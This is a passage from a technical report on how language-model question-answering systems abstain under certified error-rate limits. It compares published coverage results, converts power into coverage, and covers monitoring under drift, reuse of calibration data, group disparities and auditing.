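A reviewer may make more errors than usual on these questions, because two models have already abstained on them. Jung and colleagues collected three to five human judgments on each of a sample of ChatArena items. On items where the model judges abstained, 82% of annotators chose the majority preference, compared with 90% on the other items. The annotators were judging preferences, but people may also disagree more on factual questions where models abstain. To limit the error rate of the whole system, a developer can treat the reviewer as another stage and have experts check a random sample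 of the reviewer's answers.

Reviewers also have limited time. With 10,000 questions a day, a 20% deferral rate means 2,000 reviews, or 100 hours of work at three minutes each. If the 20% estimate comes from 1,000 calibration questions, its exact upper limit at a 10% failure probability is 21.7%, so the true average could be almost 2,200 reviews a day. When the queue gets too long, the system can return "I don't know" without invalidating the certificate. If the operator instead lowers a threshold to send fewer questions to reviewers, the original certificate no longer applies. The developer could certify a looser pair of thresholds in advance, with a higher target error rate that users know about.

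Human review is often the largest cost. Suppose a review costs $2 and a large-model call costs 1 cent. Each day, 2,000 reviews cost $4,000, while 4,000 large-model calls, one per question, cost $40. Sampling ten answers per question instead of one would add $360 a day, which the operator would recover if the extra samples improved the confidence signal enough to avoid 180 reviews.

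## How many questions remain answered on open-domain question answering

On TriviaQA, systems that return one answer or abstain have answered from none to all of the questions under error limits of 10% to 20%. Most of this range comes from differences in how often each model was wrong, according to the study's grader. The ranking of answers and the amount of calibration data explain much of the rest.

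The table gives results for five methods from earlier sections. The last is an asymptotic rule from *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (Lin and Dong, 2026). "Error" is the selective error rate measured on test questions. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues limit the joint error rate instead, so their selective error rates are the measured joint error rate divided by coverage. A dash marks a missing figure.

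| Method | Questions and model | Grader | Signal | Calibration data | α | δ | Coverage | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal Abstention | TriviaQA, Gemini Pro | Word recall ≥ 0.5 | Expected match count | 800 questions | 10% (joint) | none | 34.7% | 20.5% |
| Conformal Abstention | TriviaQA, Gemini Pro | Word recall ≥ 0.5 | Expected match count | 800 questions | 20% (joint) | none | 88.5% | 16.0% |
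| Conformal Abstention | Temporal Sequences, Gemini Pro | Language model | Expected match count | 3,200 questions | 5% (joint) | none | 66.9% | 5.2% |
| Conformal Abstention | Temporal Sequences, Gemini Pro | Language model | Expected match count | 3,200 questions | 10% (joint) | none | 88.3% | 9.3% |
| COIN | TriviaQA, Qwen2.5-14B | Similarity ≥ 0.7 | Semantic entropy | Half the data | 15% | 5% | – | 12.6% |
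| CIC | TriviaQA, Qwen2.5-7B | Similarity ≥ 0.6 | Semantic entropy | Half the data | 5% | – | 39.0% | 3.7% |
| CIC | TriviaQA, Qwen2.5-7B | Similarity ≥ 0.6 | Semantic entropy | Half the data | 10% | – | 83.3% | 9.1% |
| SC-LEC | TriviaQA, Qwen2.5-7B | – | Length-corrected likelihood | 60% of the data, in two parts | 20% | 5% | 0.4% | 12.2% |
| SC-LEC | TriviaQA, Qwen2.5-32B | – | Length-corrected likelihood | 60% of the data, in two parts | 20% | 5% | 39.0% | 10.4% |
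| Asymptotic | CoQA, average of two small models | – | Two entropy measures | – | 15% | none | 46.2% | 14.3% |

The COIN and CIC rows use the exact binomial bound, and the SC-LEC rows use the direct certificate.

For Conformal Abstention, the table shows only the rule whose guarantee holds on average, because the published results for two of the high-probability rules are inconsistent with valid bounds. Even with no mistakes on ten calibration questions, the exact upper limit on the error rate at δ = 5% is 26%. A valid rule with a 10% target would therefore abstain on everything, but the Hoeffding-Bentkus rule answered 80% of Temporal Sequences questions. With 300 calibration questions, its joint error rate averaged 11.4%, above the target.

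### What can be compared

Rows from the same study usually share a grader and a signal, so comparing models or targets within a study is reasonable. Comparisons between studies are much less reliable. For example, Qwen2.5-7B answered 83% of TriviaQA questions at a 10% target with CIC, but only 0.4% at a looser 20% target with SC-LEC.

SC-LEC's cautious search explains only part of that gap. Wang and colleagues also ran LEC, the earlier rule without a valid proof, on the same answers, and it let the model answer only 35% of questions. If the model's base error rate had been below 20%, LEC could have let it answer nearly all of them. The model must therefore have been wrong on more than 20% of questions by that study's grades, compared with 12.5% by CIC's.

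Dong and Shinnou count an answer as right if its sentence similarity to the reference is at least 0.6. By this standard, Qwen2.5-3B gets 16% of TriviaQA questions wrong. Kotte required an exact match and found the same model wrong on about 55%. At a 10% target, the abstention floor is 7% with the first figure and 50% with the second. The true error rate is probably in between, because exact match rejects many right answers, while a similarity test can accept a wrong name or date that resembles the right one.

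The cut-off on the similarity score may also matter a lot. Wang and colleagues used 0.7 instead of 0.6 in the COIN experiments. At a target error rate of 23%, 19% of the answers returned from Qwen2.5-14B were wrong, which suggests a base error rate of at least 19%. Dong and Shinnou measured a base error rate of 8.8% for the same model and benchmark. Different prompts may explain part of the difference.

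Studies also differ in how they average coverage when calibration fails. The SC-LEC averages count failures as zero coverage, whereas Dong and Shinnou average only over the splits in which their search found a threshold. At a 5% target, Qwen2.5-3B answered 24% of questions on average in those splits, but the search failed in 34 of 100. Counting the failed splits as zero lowers the average to 16%. The 30% reported for Vicuna-7B comes from a single successful split.

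### Converting power into coverage

Many papers report power, the share of the model's right answers that the system returns. Power and coverage are linked through the share of all questions that receive a right answer. This share is the coverage multiplied by the accuracy of the returned answers. It is also the power multiplied by the model's overall accuracy, so

coverage × (1 − selective error rate) = power × (1 − μ)

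Suppose two systems each have a power of 80%, and 10% of the answers each one returns are wrong. If the first system's model has a base error rate of 10%, its coverage is 0.8 × 0.9 / 0.9 = 80%. If the second system's model has a base error rate of 60%, its coverage is 0.8 × 0.4 / 0.9 = 36%. The second system answers "I don't know" to almost two-thirds of questions, although it has the same power as the first.

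Dong and Shinnou use "power" for what this report calls coverage. At a 10% target error rate, Qwen2.5-3B answered 51.7% of TriviaQA questions with an error rate of 8.6%. The base error rate was 16.3%, so power in the usual sense, the share of correct answers that were kept, was 0.517 × 0.914 / 0.837 = 56%.

COIN's power figures also need correcting because a split counts as zero when its test error exceeds the target. On CommonsenseQA with Qwen2.5-14B and a 15% target, Wang and colleagues report a power of 85%. With the same model, benchmark and target, Dong and Shinnou's system answered 95.9% of questions, which converts to a power of 99%. The average test error was about 14% in both studies. If COIN's results varied as much between splits as Dong and Shinnou's did, about one split in nine would exceed the target and score zero, which would explain most of the difference in power.

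This scoring also affects COIN's comparison with Conformal Alignment, which scored 36 percentage points lower on the same task. Conformal Alignment controls the error only on average, not in each split, and its average error is usually close to the target, so roughly half of its splits could exceed the target and score zero. If it had kept 98% of the right answers in every split but half the splits had scored zero, its reported power would have been 49%, the value in the comparison. It may therefore have kept far more than 49% of the right answers.

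### The base error rate matters most

Dong and Shinnou's TriviaQA results show the effect of the base error rate most clearly, because all seven models had the same grader and type of signal. The ceiling in the table is the highest coverage a perfect ranking would allow at a 10% target.

| Model | Base error rate | Ceiling at 10% target | Coverage at 10% target | Coverage at 5% target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
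| Qwen2.5-14B | 8.8% | 100% | 99.9% | 62.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11.5% | 98% | 93.7% | 71.6% |
| Vicuna-13B | 11.6% | 98% | 89.1% | 56.7% |
| OpenChat-3.5 | 11.8% | 98% | 92.9% | 67.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.5% | 97% | 83.3% | 39.0% (4 failed splits) |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 16.3% | 93% | 51.7% | 23.8% (34 failed splits) |
| Vicuna-7B | 16.9% | 92% | 56.7% | 29.9% (99 failed splits) |

Qwen2.5-3B's base error rate is about five percentage points higher than Llama-3.1-8B's. Its coverage ceiling at a 10% error target is only five points lower, but its actual coverage is 42 points lower. Per 100 questions, the system withheld about 3 right and 3 wrong answers for Llama, and about 36 right and 12 wrong answers for Qwen. Coverage drops this sharply because the least confident answers include many mistakes, but once those are withheld, removing each further mistake means withholding several right answers.

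The SC-LEC experiments suggest the same pattern across benchmarks. The signals ranked answers about equally well on TriviaQA (AUROC 0.79 to 0.84) and CommonsenseQA (0.80 to 0.85). At a 20% target, however, SC-LEC answered 61% to 78% of CommonsenseQA questions and only 0.4% to 39% of TriviaQA questions. LEC answered at least 95% of CommonsenseQA questions, so the models' base error rates there must have been close to 20% or lower. It answered 35% to 64% of TriviaQA questions, which points to much higher base error rates.

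Gemini Pro shows a similar contrast. When it answered nearly every question, it was wrong on about 12% of Temporal Sequences questions and 20% of TriviaQA questions. At a 10% joint target with the same signal, it answered 88% of Temporal Sequences questions and 35% of TriviaQA questions. The two benchmarks had different graders and calibration sizes, so the base error rate may not be the only cause of this gap.

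### What a better ranking can add

For a given model and set of questions, the confidence signal can still make a large difference to how many questions are answered. On Temporal Sequences at a 5% joint target, Gemini Pro answered 67% of questions with the expected match count and 39% with likelihood. The error rate among returned answers was also lower with the match count, at 5% compared with 10%.

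On TriviaQA, the better signal depended on the target. At a 20% joint target, the system answered 88% of questions using the expected match count and 63% using likelihood. At a 10% target, it answered 35% using the expected match count and 46% using likelihood.

At the 10% target, the expected match count reduced the joint error rate mainly by withholding more answers. The error rate among returned answers was 20.5%, about the same as the model's base error rate, so there is no sign that the returned answers were more reliable. The 20.5% figure is based on about 70 answers from a test set of about 200 questions, and it could be several points too high or too low.

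At the same target, the plain match count abstained on every question. The averages from smaller calibration sets imply that all ten samples agreed with the main answer on about 81% of test questions, and that about 15% of those answers were wrong. The joint error rate at the strictest useful threshold was therefore about 12%. Agreement cannot detect these errors because the model repeated the same wrong answer in every sample, and any stricter threshold would have rejected every question.

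In the CIC results, ranking matters more at the stricter target. Qwen2.5-14B has the lowest base error rate of the seven models, but at a 5% target it answered fewer questions than Llama-3.1-8B or OpenChat-3.5. Its mistakes must have been harder to separate from its correct answers.

### What more calibration data can add

A smaller calibration set requires a wider statistical margin, so the system uses less of the error it is allowed. In the COIN experiments on TriviaQA with a 15% error target, Wang and colleagues measured an error rate of 12.6% when they calibrated on half the data, 11.9% with three tenths, and 10.2% with one tenth. The unused allowance doubled from 2.4 to 4.8 percentage points.

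How much a wider margin lowers coverage depends on the base error rate. Hoeffding's inequality has a wider margin than the exact binomial bound. In Dong and Shinnou's results at a 10% target error rate, switching from the exact bound to Hoeffding lowered coverage from 94% to 90% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 52% to 38% for Qwen2.5-3B.

When a guarantee holds on average, more calibration data mainly makes the result more predictable. On Temporal Sequences at a 5% joint target, Conformal Abstention averaged 64% coverage with 20 calibration questions and 67% with 3,200. The reported uncertainty around the average shrank from 17 percentage points to 1. A developer with 20 questions might therefore get coverage well above or below the average.

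Lin and Dong try to gain coverage by replacing the high-probability margin with a small correction. Their rule uses the same running total as LEC, but the total must be about −(1 − α) or lower at the chosen threshold and at every stricter one. At a 15% target, this takes at least six right answers, so the list of thresholds must start where the system returns at least six answers. Otherwise, the rule can never accept a threshold.

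On CoQA, this rule answered 46.2% of questions, about six percentage points more than a rule based on Hoeffding's inequality. Hoeffding's inequality is a weak baseline, because the exact binomial bound allows more answers and also keeps a finite-sample guarantee. In Dong and Shinnou's TriviaQA results at the same 15% target, switching from Hoeffding's to the exact bound raised coverage by 8 points for Qwen2.5-3B and 6 for Vicuna-7B. Giving up the guarantee may therefore add little coverage.

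### Easy questions, hard questions and supplied documents

TriviaQA is relatively easy for current methods because many of its facts appear often in models' training text. NQ Open is harder, at least under exact-match grading. At a 10% target, the abstention floor for Kotte's models was about twice as high on NQ Open as on TriviaQA.

These figures are for closed-book answering, in which the model relies only on its memory. Supplying a document that contains the answer can lower the base error rate sharply. Suppose a model is right 30% of the time without a useful document and 95% of the time with one. If a search finds a useful document for 80% of questions, the base error rate falls from 70% to 18%, and the abstention floor at a 10% target falls from 67% to 9%.

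In the BalanceRAG experiments on Natural Questions, the model returned more than four times as many correct answers with retrieved documents as from memory. But retrieval introduces a new kind of mistake. If a document is outdated or about the wrong person, the model may copy the same false answer into every sample, so agreement between samples will be high.

Temporal Sequences is closer to answering from a document than to open-domain recall. Each question lists where a person was at various times and asks when they could have gone somewhere else, so the model needs no outside facts. High coverage on this task therefore provides little evidence about closed-book questions.

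### Multiple-choice questions as a contrast

Closed answer formats avoid having to judge different wordings, and a model that guesses among four options is right a quarter of the time. The model's probabilities for the options also give a direct measure of its confidence. At a 15% target error rate, Lin and Dong's system answered 58.7% of questions from MedMCQA, a medical multiple-choice benchmark, with an error rate of 13.8%. That share is 12 percentage points higher than on CoQA, although the benchmarks differ in subject and difficulty as well as format.

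Models do not consistently answer more multiple-choice questions than free-form ones across studies. With SC-LEC and a 20% error target, Qwen2.5-7B answered 93% of ARC-Challenge questions and 67% of CommonsenseQA, but only 0.4% of TriviaQA. With CIC and a 10% target, the same model answered 77% of CommonsenseQA and 83% of TriviaQA. The lenient similarity grader probably explains much of this reversal, because it made TriviaQA look easier than a multiple-choice test. Coverage on multiple-choice questions is therefore a poor predictor of how often a system will answer free-form ones.

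### Current models and hard factual questions

None of these studies tested a 2026 frontier model, and there appears to be no published certificate for one on open-domain questions. The best available substitute is calculating the abstention floor from a model's accuracy on hard short-fact benchmarks, such as SimpleQA Verified and AA-Omniscience.

These benchmarks let a model decline a question, so 1 minus accuracy includes both declined questions and wrong answers. If c is the share of all questions that the model answers correctly, the system can return answers to at most c / (1 − α) of all questions. The floor on abstention is therefore the larger of 1 − c / (1 − α) and the share of questions the model declines.

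The table applies this formula to a range of accuracies, assuming the model declines no questions. The last column replaces the perfect ranking with one with an AUROC of 0.82, using the same bell-curve assumption as the earlier TriviaQA estimate. All the figures are calculations, not certified results.

| Questions answered correctly | Abstention floor at α = 5% | Abstention floor at α = 10% | Estimated abstention at α = 10% with AUROC 0.82 |
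|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 68% | 67% | 97% |
| 50% | 47% | 44% | 84% |
| 70% | 26% | 22% | 52% |
| 80% | 16% | 11% | 26% |
| 90% | 5% | 0% | 0% |

The I-CALM experiments tested two recent small models on PopQA. Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite was right on about 47% of all questions, so it would have to abstain on at least 51% of them to meet a 5% error target and 48% to meet a 10% target. GPT-5 mini was right on about 23%, which raises those minimums to 76% and 75%. Both models were told to say "I don't know" when uncertain, so they may have withheld some right answers, and the minimums could be lower without that instruction.

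Tightening the target from 10% to 5% barely changes these floors, because most of the abstention comes from questions that the models cannot answer correctly. For a model that is right on half the questions, the estimated abstention rate with a realistic ranking is 84%, compared with a floor of 44%, so the system would answer about one question in six. A stronger model or a good document search would help more than extra calibration data, since both the floor and the estimate already assume that the developer knows the exact error rate at every threshold.

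## Checking that the guarantee holds in use

A certificate applies to one system answering one kind of question. Its guarantee can fail if users ask about new things, if developers update the model, or if the calibration was flawed from the start. These failures are hard to see in the answers, because a wrong answer above the threshold looks like a right one. Anyone judging a deployed system therefore needs a record of how the developer set the threshold and a steady supply of freshly graded answers.

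### When the questions change

After a product launch, a help desk's model may answer questions about the new product less accurately but just as confidently, so a threshold set before the launch would let more wrong answers through.

Kotte tested this by setting thresholds on one dataset and using them on another. Twelve of the 16 transfers went from finding names in news articles to finding them in social media posts or Wikipedia, and four went from TriviaQA to NQ Open. With the threshold fixed, the error rate exceeded the 10% target in 14 of the 16 transfers. In the other two, the system met the target but returned almost nothing. On the four question-answering transfers, 39% to 56% of the returned answers were wrong. These were severe changes, since the models' base error rates on the new datasets were 40% to 84%. Even with a perfect ranking, the system would have had to abstain on at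 least a third of the inputs to meet the target.

Kotte also tried adaptive conformal inference, which adjusts the threshold slightly after each question. It exceeded the target error rate on 14 of 16 transfers at all seven step sizes. But the update rule printed in the paper lowers the threshold after a mistake, so the system answers more often when it is making more mistakes. This would explain why, at the main step size, it abstained on at most 10% of inputs in half of the runs. The result is therefore weak evidence against adaptive rules in general. A rule that raised the threshold after a mistake would still target only the joint error rate, and the selective error rate can be much higher than that when coverage is low.

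An operator can watch for such changes without grading answers by tracking coverage, the mix of topics and the spread of confidence values. Coverage can stay stable despite a change, because a model can be confidently wrong on new topics. To correct for a change, the operator can grade a random sample of the new questions, recalculate the abstention floor and, if the target is still attainable, recalibrate. When only the mix of known question types has changed, the developer may be able to reweight the old calibration data instead, as in batch selection. *Anytime-Valid Conformal Risk Control* (2026) includes an extension of this kind.

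### Running monitors

An operator can monitor the error rate with the betting test from threshold setting, this time betting that the rate is above the target. With a 5% target, the operator starts with one unit of money and grades a random sample of returned answers as they arrive. Each wrong answer multiplies the money by 1.6, and each right one multiplies it by 0.968. If the true error rate stays at or below 5%, the chance of ever reaching 20 units is at most 5%, however often the operator checks. If the rate is 8% from the start, the money reaches 20 units after about 400 graded answers on average.

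A long record of few errors delays the alarm. After 1,000 answers with a 3% error rate, the test has almost no money left to bet, and a rise to 8% would take about 2,500 more answers to trigger the alarm. The operator can restart the test every month, but each restart adds a new 5% chance of a false alarm. *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (2026) instead estimates the error rate within a recent window of questions. It labels a random sample from the window, then bounds the selective error rate by dividing an upper limit on the share of questions answered wrongly by a lower limit on coverage. If those limits are 3% and 50%, the selective error rate in the window is at most 6%.

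Other monitors decide which answers the system may return. *Conformal Selective Acting* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) describes a system that runs a betting test for each of 15 thresholds and uses the loosest one that has passed. A checking program grades every proposed answer, including those the system withholds. The number of questions needed to certify a threshold grows with the inverse square of its safety margin, and Khosravi and Huo prove that no test can improve on this rate. Their guarantee allows the error rate to exceed the target by an amount that shrinks as the system returns more answers. It assumes that drift is limited and that the error rate is lower at higher confidence.

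They also tested the monitor in 16 settings with the questions arranged in deliberately damaging orders. The error rate never exceeded the target, but in nine settings the system never answered. Three methods with thresholds fixed in advance each exceeded the target in four to seven settings and never answered in eight to ten. The nine settings in which the system never answered contradict the claim in the paper's abstract that the monitor keeps answering in every setting.

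### Feedback only on answered questions

In most deployed systems, the operator finds out whether an answer was right only if a user saw it. If the system stops answering billing questions after a run of mistakes, the operator gets no more feedback on that topic and cannot tell when the model has become reliable on it again. The operator could lower the threshold to find out, but users would then see any mistakes the model still makes.

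Kotte proves that, if the questions can change arbitrarily, a system with this kind of feedback cannot guarantee an error rate below α at every moment unless it never answers. In the proof, the first answer returned is wrong, so the error rate at that moment is 100%. The same argument applies to a system that receives grades for every question, because it too must answer before seeing the grade. The practical advantage of full feedback is that the system can gather evidence while it abstains.

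Kotte's own full-feedback monitor never exceeded the target error rate on the 16 transfers, but only because it abstained on almost everything. On a JSON extraction task where the 10% target was attainable, it returned 65% of the outputs, and none of those were wrong. An operator can get some of the same benefit by having people grade a random sample of the withheld answers.

*Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (Lee, Jung and Park, 2025) presents ExAUL, a method that learns when to abstain using only a thumbs up or down on returned answers. It keeps a weight for each of 1,000 confidence thresholds and picks one at random for each question, favouring those with high weights. If the system returns an answer with a confidence of 0.8, every threshold up to 0.8 would have led to the same choice, so one vote updates all their weights. If it abstains instead, the method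 updates the weights of all thresholds above 0.8, since they would also have led to abstention. Thresholds that lead to mistakes or needless abstentions lose weight.

The guarantee holds even if someone chooses the questions to cause mistakes, but it covers the whole stream of T questions and lets the error rate exceed the target α by an amount that shrinks in proportion to 1/√T. With 60,000 questions, 80% coverage and a 5% failure probability, this excess can be about 6.5 percentage points. In tests with GPT-5.4 and a 10% target, the error rate was 7.0% when a fifth of the questions came from Natural Questions and the rest from the easier TriviaQA, and 13.8% when four fifths came from Natural Questions.

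These tests assumed a vote on every returned answer, but real users vote on only a few and may be more likely to complain than to praise. The votes came from a language model, which disagreed with human labels on about 8% of answers in a separate check, almost as high as the target error rate.

### Reusing the calibration data

A certificate can also be invalid from the start if the developer keeps rewriting the prompt and recalibrating on the same questions until one version passes. If five prompts all have true error rates just above the target and δ is 10%, the chance that at least one passes is up to 41%, assuming independent results. The same problem arises when the developer chooses the confidence signal or relaxes the target after seeing the results.

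When the calibration data was also used to fit the method, the usual sign is an error rate on that data well below the rate on fresh questions. In an earlier analysis, Kotte found that combining confidence signals raised AUROC by an average of 0.026 on the data used to fit the combination, but by only 0.004 on separate data.

The three separate sets of questions that Yu and Liu require prevent this. The developer may experiment freely on the training and tuning sets, but must fix the model, the signal, the list of thresholds, α and δ before opening the certification set, and may then use that set only once. The certification set can be large, because their certificate requires at least

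n = 32 × ln(32m/δ) / (minimum coverage)

questions for m threshold pairs. With 20 pairs and δ = 10%, this is about 700 questions for a minimum coverage of 40% and 2,800 for 10%.

A developer who expects to need several attempts can plan for them. For example, five candidate prompts fixed in advance can share one certification set if the developer tests each at δ = 2%. After an unplanned failure, the safe course is to grade new questions. An auditor should ask how many versions the developer tried, including those that failed, because the final certificate doesn't show this.

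### Changes to the system

Changing the model, the prompt, the decoding settings or the retrieval index voids the certificate, even if the change is an improvement. Suppose a model returns 400 of 1,000 answers and gets 16 of them wrong, an error rate of 4%. A new version is more accurate overall but also more consistent in its mistakes, so at the same threshold it returns 700 answers and gets 49 of them wrong, which raises the error rate among returned answers to 7%.

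Some of these changes are easy to miss. A provider may update a model without changing its name, an engineer may reduce the number of samples from ten to five to save money, or a retrieval index may change every night. The operator can catch many of these changes by sending the same few hundred questions through the system each day and comparing the answers and confidence values with the originals. A difference shows that the system in use is no longer the certified one, although it doesn't prove that the error rate has risen. Kotte recommends validating the guarantee for each deployment setup, because the model family or weight compression could affect the confidence signal.

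The operator should pin the model version where possible and recalibrate after each change. A system that changes constantly needs a running monitor instead. Khosravi and Huo tested their monitor on five benchmark-model pairs covering four models, and fine-tuned the model after every 100 questions. None of 100 test streams exceeded its target error rate, and the system answered at least half of the questions. But the targets were loose, at 15% to 40%, and they lengthened the streams by repeating questions in shuffled order.

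### Groups behind the average

A system can meet its target overall and still be unreliable for some of its users. Suppose common topics account for four fifths of returned answers and have a 2% error rate, while rare topics account for the other fifth and have a 17% error rate. The overall rate is

0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 17% = 5%

A certified error rate of 5% is correct on average, but a user who asks only about rare topics gets a wrong answer about one time in six. The overall error rate also rises to 8% if rare topics grow to two fifths of the returned answers, even though the model is no worse on either kind of topic.

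Abstention can widen gaps in error rates between groups. Suppose a model gets 10% of common questions and 22% of rare ones wrong without abstention. Abstention could lower both error rates yet widen the gap from 12 to 15 percentage points. This happens when the model is confident in its mistakes on rare topics, so the threshold removes fewer of them. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) found this effect in classifiers and calls it insidious because average accuracy generally improves at the same time. Abstention could still work well if the model was equally accurate on all groups before abstaining.

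There is less evidence for language models. In the ExAUL tests, 16% to 21% of the answers returned on Natural Questions were wrong, compared with 5% to 7% on TriviaQA. Lee, Jung and Park state that their guarantee covers the whole stream, not each dataset separately. A large gap can therefore remain after abstention, but these figures don't show whether abstention widened it.

The remedy is to certify each group separately, which takes more labels. At a 5% target with δ = 10%, a single certificate requires at least 45 graded answers, even if none contain errors. Two groups that share δ equally require at least 59 each. If rare topics make up a fifth of returned answers, the developer has to collect about 295 answers to get 59 on rare topics, or grade extra questions about them. A group with a high error rate also needs a stricter threshold, so its users will get fewer answers.

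Kotte's results with smaller calibration sets give a rough idea of how much harder certification becomes when each group has less data. The betting bound certified 11.9% of configurations when 70% of each dataset was available for calibration, but only 4.2% when 10% was. A developer should therefore choose a few groups that matter, define them before calibration, and make sure the system can identify them from the question alone.

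### Testing the claim on fresh answers

An auditor can test a certified 5% error rate by having people grade a random sample of recently returned answers. The table uses a one-sided exact binomial test that rejects a true 5% claim at most 5% of the time. The last column gives the chance that the test rejects the claim when the true error rate is 8%.

| Returned answers graded | Mistakes needed to reject the 5% claim | Chance of detecting a true 8% |
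|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 28% |
| 200 | 16 | 54% |
| 400 | 28 | 79% |
| 600 | 40 | 90% |

At 40% coverage, the system receives about 1,500 questions for every 600 it answers. A small audit that finds no problem is weak evidence, since even nine mistakes in 100 answers would not be enough to reject the claimed error rate. Large differences in error rate between groups are easier to detect. In the example above, a sample of 400 answers would contain about 80 on rare topics. Eight mistakes among those 80 would be enough to reject a 5% error rate for that group, and if the group's true error rate were 17%, an audit would find at least that many about 97% of the time.

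The table applies to a single test planned in advance. If the true error rate is 5% and each test has a 5% chance of a false rejection, an auditor who repeats the test on new answers every month has a 64% chance of at least one false rejection in 20 months. The running monitor avoids this problem.

A test split with an error rate above α does not refute a guarantee that holds on average. The excess may be chance, because a system with a true error rate of 4% makes six or more mistakes in 100 answers about a fifth of the time. The true rate can also exceed α for some calibration sets, because the guarantee averages over them. To test the guarantee, a researcher has to repeat the whole calibration many times with independent data and pool the results. Repeated random splits of one dataset are weaker evidence because the splits share questions.

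A high-probability guarantee also allows some failures. When Kotte set δ to 20%, 3 of the 89 configurations that the betting bound certified exceeded their targets on test questions, well within the 20% allowed. Whether the guarantee allows a failure matters less to the operator of a single system. If 40 of 600 returned answers are wrong, the system needs recalibration even if the theorem behind it is sound.

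### A short audit list

- Ask which error rate the certificate limits, and whether the limit holds on average or with probability 1 − δ.
- Check who or what graded the calibration answers, and how often that grader passes wrong ones.
- Find out when the developer fixed the prompt, signal, thresholds and target, and how many times they used the certification set.
- Compare the current model version, decoding settings and retrieval index with those used at calibration.
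- Compare current coverage and the mix of topics with the calibration data.
- Have people grade a random sample of returned answers, large enough to detect an error rate that would matter, and break the results down by group.
- Grade some withheld answers too.
- Ask who acts when a monitor raises an alarm, and whether that person can raise the threshold or stop the system from answering.
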